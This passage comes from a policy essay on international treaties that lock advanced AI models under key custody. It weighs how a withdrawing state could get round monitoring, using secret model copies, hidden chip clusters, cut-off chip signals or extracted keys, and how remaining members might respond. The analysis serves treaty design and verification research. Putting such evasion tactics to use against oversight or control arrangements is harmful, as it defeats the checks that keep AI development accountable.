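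Ukraine lacked the codes but had some control over the people who operated the missiles. Its defence ministry paid and housed the missile troops, many of whom had sworn loyalty to Ukraine. Yuri Kostenko, who headed a parliamentary commission on the weapons, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Wants Own Finger on Nuclear Button* (1993) that "no one fully controls the weapons in Ukraine today." Russia could launch the missiles, he said, but could remove them from Ukraine only by military force.

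The Ukrainian government at first wanted a way to stop a launch. Under a procedure agreed with Russia, the commander of the missile army in Ukraine would telephone President Leonid Kravchuk for approval before passing on a launch order. But the commander had not sworn loyalty to Ukraine, and nothing physically prevented him from ignoring the president. According to Budjeryn, the director of a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems told the country's defence council in April 1992 that an electronic "blocking button" could not be added without Russia's consent. Members of parliament discussed cruder methods, such as dumping sand on the silos. De Andreis and Calogero suggest that parking a truck on top of a silo would also have worked.

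Ukraine would have found it much harder to use the weapons itself, and published accounts disagree about how long that would have taken:

- Senior Russian officers told TIME that Ukraine was trying to break the codes and would need six months to a year. They were particularly worried about the cruise missiles and bombs.
- A Belfer Center account says that Ukraine lacked key elements of a nuclear weapons programme but could have developed them "in a relatively short time". It doesn't specify a number of months.
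- De Andreis and Calogero doubted that Ukraine could make good use of the long-range missiles at all. They thought it probably could not retarget them without satellite measurements that it did not have.

These accounts differ partly because they are about different tasks. Breaking the code on a bomb does not give a country a missile it can aim. Of Ukraine's two types of long-range missile, the SS-24 could not hit targets closer than about 2,000 kilometres, which ruled out Moscow. The SS-19 could hit closer targets, but Ukraine could not maintain it properly. The Russian officers understood the codes better than most outsiders, but they had a motive to make the danger sound urgent, since Russia wanted the weapons back.

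De Andreis and Calogero also considered whether Ukraine might take the warheads off the missiles and drop them from aircraft. They called this "a rather convoluted route" for a country that already had most of what it needed to build new bombs. Similarly, if State A still had its engineers and plenty of chips, it might train a new model instead of attacking the lock on its old one.

In other ways A's task would be easier than Ukraine's. A might need to break into only one chip, whereas Ukraine had hundreds of separate weapons to unlock. A also would not need satellite data or missiles. Nuclear weapons need regular servicing, much of which only Russia could provide. An encrypted file does not deteriorate, though the model inside it gradually falls behind newer ones.

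Ukraine also had some inside knowledge of the lock. A factory there had built the code devices for Soviet ballistic missiles, although the design centre was in St Petersburg. Members of a key treaty would need to consider this before choosing who makes the secure chips. If A's own companies made them, A would know how they worked and might have found a weakness, or built one in.

It is hard to say how well the codes would have held, because Ukraine's leaders never committed to keeping the weapons. Parliament had declared in 1990 that the country intended to become non-nuclear. Budjeryn finds that officials began to claim ownership in 1992 but mostly wanted compensation, security guarantees and recognition as Russia's equal. Some politicians wanted to keep part of the arsenal for a while, but very few argued for a permanent deterrent.

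In January 1994, the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia and receive compensation worth an estimated $1 billion for the uranium in them, mostly as fuel for its nuclear power stations. The United States soon doubled its aid for economic reform and for disarmament to $350 million each. Ukraine insisted that the compensation keep pace with the warhead shipments. De Andreis and Calogero report that by late that year Ukraine had sent 360 warheads in four trainloads and Russia had supplied 100 tonnes of fuel. Ukraine joined the NPT in December 1994 after receiving written security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia.

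The codes probably helped by giving diplomats time. In the little over two years between the Soviet Union's collapse and the January agreement, Washington went from wanting Ukraine to fulfil its promises before it received aid to being willing to start the aid first. But the Russian officers thought Ukraine needed at most a year to break the codes. If they were right, Ukraine's own choices did more than the lock to decide the outcome. A state that left a key treaty specifically to use its model would probably try much harder to unlock it than Ukraine did.

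Russia's move into Crimea in 2014 may also make governments less willing to accept such a bargain. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wrote at the time that Russia was acting against explicit commitments it had made to secure Ukraine's non-nuclear status. Ukraine had already sent the warheads away, so it could not undo its side of the deal. A government might reasonably hesitate to let a custodian destroy the key to its best model in exchange for promises.

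### When a delay gives warning

If A can eventually get a restricted model whatever the custodian does, what is gained by delaying it? American officials faced a similar question in 1946, when they were considering how to control atomic energy. A board of consultants to the State Department set out the resulting proposal in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Historians usually call it *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, whose committee directed the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board.

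Under the plan, no country would own atomic weapons, nuclear material or the plants that could make it. An international body would own the plants and stockpiles and spread them across countries to keep a strategic balance. A government could still send soldiers to seize the plants on its territory, but the consultants thought this would be "a clear signal of warlike intent". The country would then still have to produce its weapons. The plan was meant to prevent a surprise atomic attack, and it could do that even if it couldn't stop a determined country from building a bomb.

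The same argument works for key custody if A has to do something visible before it can run a restricted model. The delay is then useful even if A eventually succeeds. Suppose A has no secret copy and must break into a chip to get the key. It would probably expel the inspectors first, or at least stop the chips from sending their regular signals. If extracting the key then took six months, the other members would have most of that time to respond. They would get a similar warning if A had to retrain the model on 100,000 chips that inspectors had been monitoring.

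This argument fails if A has a secret copy, because A doesn't have to seize anything. Its withdrawal would still be public, but the other members wouldn't learn how soon A could run the model. The lock might even mislead them. If they believed that A needed 145 days to train a replacement, they might spend the first month negotiating while A was already using its copy. And if A had started using the copy while it was still a member, they might have had no warning.

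Hidden chips also weaken the argument, though less completely. Retraining on 5,000 undeclared chips might take 321 days, but the other states could use that time to act only if someone discovered the run. Otherwise, the finished model would be their first sign of it.

Even a visible act may be hard to interpret. In early 1992, Ukraine suspended the transfer of its shorter-range weapons to Russia. Budjeryn records that American officials correctly judged that Ukraine was bargaining and did not intend to keep the weapons. But the later TIME report said there was little doubt that Ukraine had decided to become a nuclear power, which turned out to be wrong. State A might disconnect its chips from the custodian as a bargaining move, and the other states could mistake this for an attempt to extract the key.

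The 1946 consultants also recognised that technology could make violations harder to see. The uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used huge amounts of power. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says this would probably always be true but was not a law of nature, and warns that new methods could offer new ways to evade control.

In AI, better algorithms would have this effect even if chips never improved. If 100,000 chips can train A's model in 145 days now, and efficiency triples every year, then in two years about 11,000 chips could train it in the same time. After four years A would need about 1,200, and after six years fewer than 140. Inspectors who kept looking for a site with 100,000 chips would miss all of these, so they would have to look for smaller sites every year.

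## What the remaining states can do with the delay

The delay helps B, C and D only if they can do something useful before A has a working model. They can try to persuade A to stay, penalize it for leaving, unlock their own models, or use force. These responses work at very different speeds. Talks can start the day A gives notice, while a ban on selling chips to A could take years to have much effect.

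### Talks, sanctions and chips

Talks can succeed even at the very end of the notice period. In 1993, North Korea suspended its first withdrawal with one day left. If A says it is leaving because B has cheated, the others could inspect B. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours, explain itself within five days, and admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to send them. But that decision needs a consensus of the draft's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If B sat on the council, it could block an inspection of itself.

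If talks fail, the members can impose sanctions. In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI proposes visa bans, trade restrictions and a ban on importing AI services from non-members. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies from funding, hosting or teaching prohibited AI research anywhere, which would make it harder for A to hire foreign experts.

MIRI's plan relies most on denying chips to outsiders. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features, and three companies dominate the market for the memory the chips need. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies all belonged to the agreement, an outsider could hardly make state-of-the-art chips. The plan would be much weaker if A were the United States or China.

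A would also keep the chips it already owned, unless the treaty had made it give them up. MIRI expects a non-member's stock to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete, but A needed only 145 days to retrain its model in the earlier example. Denying A new chips would mainly limit what it could do after that.

Nuclear history gives little reason to expect sanctions to reverse an exit. Scher and colleagues note that the UN Security Council sanctioned North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, even though the country had announced its withdrawal from the NPT years before. They acknowledge that the consequences did not stop its weapons programme.

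They also mention stronger measures that members could prepare in advance, such as the United States and China installing kill switches in each other's chip clusters, or putting important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them if a member left. The draft includes neither measure. A kill switch that needed an outside signal would fail if the departing state disconnected its chips first, and a member might use its switch against a state that had not left.

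### Force against a former member

MIRI's draft would also let members attack a former member's AI programme. Under Article XII, a member may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence or is about to start. Under Article XV, this still applies to a state that has left. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It may then hack the programme to sabotage it, seize chips or bomb data centres. It must state its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or use the action to change the government.

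One objection is that this violates A's sovereignty. The draft gives A a right to leave, but lets the others use force if A then does something that only the treaty prohibits. Treaties do not normally bind states outside them, so the draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence could be so dangerous and arrive so quickly that states may have to act before it exists. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a training run that might produce a dangerous system months later is much harder to describe as imminent.

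MIRI could reply that no country has a sovereign right to build something that would kill everyone. The reply is strong if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI thinks, but A presumably disagrees, since it is leaving to build one. The reply also does little to justify using force over an ordinary locked model. Article XII covers work towards superintelligence, and a state that decrypted an older, less capable model after leaving might not be doing such work.

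The other objection is the risk of escalation, which the draft acknowledges. Under the draft, members promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action. A would no longer be a member, so this promise would not bind the state most likely to retaliate. If A had nuclear weapons, an attack on its data centres could start a nuclear war. The threat of attack might also encourage A to hide chips and begin training before it gave notice.

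The Executive Council would review each action, but MIRI says the council would decide by unanimous consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding that its own attack had been disproportionate.

Scher and colleagues defend the article by arguing that states will protect themselves regardless of any treaty, so it is better to write down the limits and make the threat clear. That is reasonable, but using force to protect a treaty may give the targeted state another reason to leave. One of their precedents is the bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and Iranian legislators have since drafted bills to leave the NPT.

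### Gan's model of a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time a country has to respond when a rival secretly breaks an agreement while remaining in it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that have paused AI development but continue safety research. The model has no keys, custodian or withdrawal clause.

One country, the leader, starts six months ahead of the other, the follower. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it learns from the leader's advances. At first diffusion supplies 81 percent of its progress. If the leader stops and the follower continues, there is less and less left to learn from the leader, so the follower slows down. When both sources of progress run at constant rates, the catch-up time T is

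T = L × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where L is the leader's original lead in months and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If u is 4, catching up takes about twice the original lead. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up over time, also gives 12 months for a six-month lead.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore needs less time to catch up, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed. It needs 12 months if it starts when the pause begins, and 5.74 months if it starts two years later.

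Under the payoffs Gan assigns, a country gains by cheating only if the other country doesn't respond effectively. Each country gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats and meets no effective response gets 3.2, while one that keeps waiting as its rival advances gets 0.6. If monitors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get the racing payoff of 1.0.

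Suppose monitors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months in which a discovery would still be useful. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

This requires mw to be at least 0.383, so a country with half as much time to respond needs twice as much monitoring.

Monitoring also has to leave each country better off than racing would. Pausing together gives each country 1.5 points more than racing, and monitoring subtracts 27m points, so neither will accept m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. Dividing 0.383 by this limit gives 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the time to respond is shorter than that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would subtract more points than the agreement adds.

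| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries a month) | Value of pausing after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Cooperation can last until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last at least until month 31.8. The game stops applying then because a country that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before Gan's pause is due to end, after 36 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree to pause.

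Gan chose the payoffs behind these dates for illustration and says no evidence supports them. The dates also depend on how similar the countries are. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. At the original monitoring cost, those two countries could not sustain an agreement even at the start. In this model, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time would be enough to deter cheating at the start of the pause, but about two in three attempts would still succeed.

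### When the exit is announced

The other states do not have to detect an announced exit, but they still need time to respond. Gan subtracts this time, called the implementation delay, from the follower's catch-up time. If A were the follower and started work at month 24, on the day it announced its exit, it would catch up in 5.74 months. If the others took two months to restart, they would have 3.74 months to spare. If A had instead started cheating in secret at month 18, when catching up takes 7.10 months, it would have 1.1 months left at the announcement and would catch up before the others restarted.

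A slow response also shortens the agreement. In Gan's example, a one-month implementation delay moves the last date for cooperation from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. Key custody could easily add such a delay if B, C and D needed weeks to agree on unlocking their own models.

The rest of Gan's model applies less well here. Gan's follower has to do research to catch up, whereas A could run a restricted model within a day if it had a secret copy or obtained the key. The lesson about timing still holds if A has to retrain. Retraining would take A less time each year as it gained more chips, whether or not anyone had broken the treaty. A 12-month notice period would help the others only if A waited until it ended before starting.

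### When both sides would stay

Aarne and Petrie use a simpler model to ask whether a state gains by being the first to abandon an agreement. Two states or blocs have agreed to restrain AI development. Continuing to cooperate is worth 1 to each. If one defects, the other does the same as soon as it finds out, and they race. Winning is worth W, while losing and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the first defector's chance of winning if it does not, both sides stay in as long as

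W × (1 − d) × q < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest that W might be at most 1.5 and d at least 10 percent. With those values, a state would need a 74 percent chance of winning for defection to be worthwhile. They think good verification could keep the chance below that, because the other state would discover the violation and respond quickly.

The result depends heavily on W, the value of winning. When W is 2, a 56 percent chance of winning is enough to make defection worthwhile. A higher risk of catastrophe makes defection less attractive. Aarne and Petrie say that if d exceeds 1/W, cooperation is stable however likely the defector is to win. This looks like a slip, since their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/W. When W is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 percent rather than 67 percent, so their model is more favourable to cooperation than they claim.

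The model is probably also too favourable because it treats losing to a rival and suffering a catastrophe as equally bad, although the paper acknowledges that a state would usually rather lose. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, defection would become worthwhile at a 61 percent chance of winning. The model also leaves out small violations, false alarms and disputes over whether anyone has defected.

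Concessions can make cooperation more stable. Aarne and Petrie point out that the weaker state could offer the stronger one better terms for joining, and the same approach could work during A's notice period. If B, C and D raised the value to A of staying from 1 to 1.1, A would need an 81 percent chance of winning to gain by leaving.

The model also helps explain why Aarne and Petrie prefer agreements that rely only on verification, in which chips report what they do but don't enforce any rules. Under such agreements, the other state can restart at once, so the first defector's chance of winning stays close to 50 percent. Rules enforced by the chips would delay that restart and raise the first defector's chance.

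Aarne and Petrie see a drawback in verification alone. Both states would have large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, a very fast and dangerous race could follow. The risk of such a race makes defection less attractive but a collapse worse. Verification alone would also fail if a state could win decisively within hours of breaking the rules, before anyone could respond, though they did not find this plausible in 2025.

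A treaty on model keys has the same problem as binding chip rules if the locks apply to every member. The locks slow all the states alike if A has no secret copy, but slow only the states that obeyed the treaty if A has one. B, C and D can reduce this disadvantage by arranging in advance how they would unlock their own models.

### Schelling and the race to rearm

Thomas Schelling's *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960) described a new approach to arms control that tried to improve deterrence rather than replace it. He later raised a similar problem about nuclear disarmament, that in a world without nuclear weapons, each country would fear another had already started to rearm. Each would have a reason to start early in a crisis if the first to start could gain a decisive lead, but nobody would gain much by starting if the others could catch up before that lead mattered.

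The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, thinks Schelling exaggerated the danger. In its view, the major powers would have disarmed only after deciding that small numbers of nuclear weapons were of little use for defeating armies. They would also have created a stronger system for using conventional forces to punish violations. They would therefore be less likely to rearm in a crisis, and less alarmed if a rival did.

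This reply applies to locked models only if the members have similarly lost interest in using them. If they locked the models because they thought running them would be disastrous for everyone, they might stay calm when A left. If they locked them to stop one another from getting ahead, each would still consider an unlocked model valuable, and Schelling's worry would apply.

A promise to unlock every model when one member leaves is meant to make A's head start too short to matter. It deters A only if A believes that B and C would actually run their models. Gan works out when a similar threat is credible. After discovering a violation, a country restarts only if the influence it expects to regain is worth more than the extra cost and the extra risk of catastrophe. In Gan's example, the gain is worth 1.2 points and the extra cost and risk total 0.8, so the country restarts. If Gan's other values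 stay the same, restarting is no longer worthwhile when the chance that a race causes a catastrophe exceeds about 53 percent.

In Gan's simulation, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather wait than respond, so monitoring cannot deter the follower. The leader's threat to respond becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. A promise to unlock everything would be similarly weak if the members thought the models were likely to kill them too.

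### Two rules for the other members' keys

Suppose A, B and C have equally good locked models and D has none. Under one rule, the custodian releases every member's key, including A's, on the day A leaves. Under the other, all the models stay locked, and B, C and D must agree before unlocking B's or C's. The table applies Aarne and Petrie's inequality to both rules, using their example values of 1.5 for winning and 10 percent for catastrophe. It assumes that A needs 145 days to retrain if it has neither a key nor a secret copy. It also uses an invented assumption that A's chance of winning is 50 percent if everyone starts together, and rises by one percentage point for every three days A is ahead or falls by one for every three days A is behind.

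| Rule | A's lead without a secret copy | Value to A of leaving | A's lead with a secret copy | Value to A of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All keys freed within a day | None | 0.68 | 1 day | 0.68 |
| Models stay locked, and the others take 30 days to unlock theirs | 115 days behind | 0.16 | 30 days | 0.81 |
| Models stay locked, and the others take 90 days to unlock theirs | 55 days behind | 0.43 | 90 days | 1.08 |

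Staying is worth 1, so A gains by leaving only in the last case. Keeping the models locked is the better deterrent if A has no secret copy, but it can fail if A has one and the others are slow, which in this example means taking more than about 72 days. Freeing every key makes a secret copy almost worthless as preparation for an exit, because A would get its key within a day anyway.

But freeing every key would start a race even if A was leaving over membership costs and had no plans for its model. Suppose freeing every key cut the chance that any member leaves from 20 percent to 10 percent. If every exit then led to a race with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the overall risk would be 1 percent. If the models stayed locked, the chance of an exit would remain 20 percent, but if only a quarter of exits led to such a race, the overall risk would be 0.5 percent.

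The timing of the release is also difficult. If the custodian released the keys when A gave notice, it would permanently unlock every model even if A meant the notice only as a bargaining move. If it waited until a 12-month notice period ended, a secret copy could give A a year's lead.

The members could instead release only the keys of the states that stay. In the example, A would then be 144 days behind without a secret copy and one day ahead with one, so leaving would be worth 0.03 or 0.68 respectively. This deters A at least as well as either of the other rules. But it also gives B and C a reason to push A out, since they could then run their models while A's stayed locked.

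Keeping the models locked but preparing to unlock them quickly avoids some of these problems. B, C and D could agree in advance what evidence would justify unlocking, set a deadline for the vote, and practise the procedure on a harmless file. With five key shares and a threshold of three, B and C would need either D or the treaty office to join them. D might refuse, since it has no model to unlock. If the office also refused, B and C's models would stay locked, even if A was already running its own.
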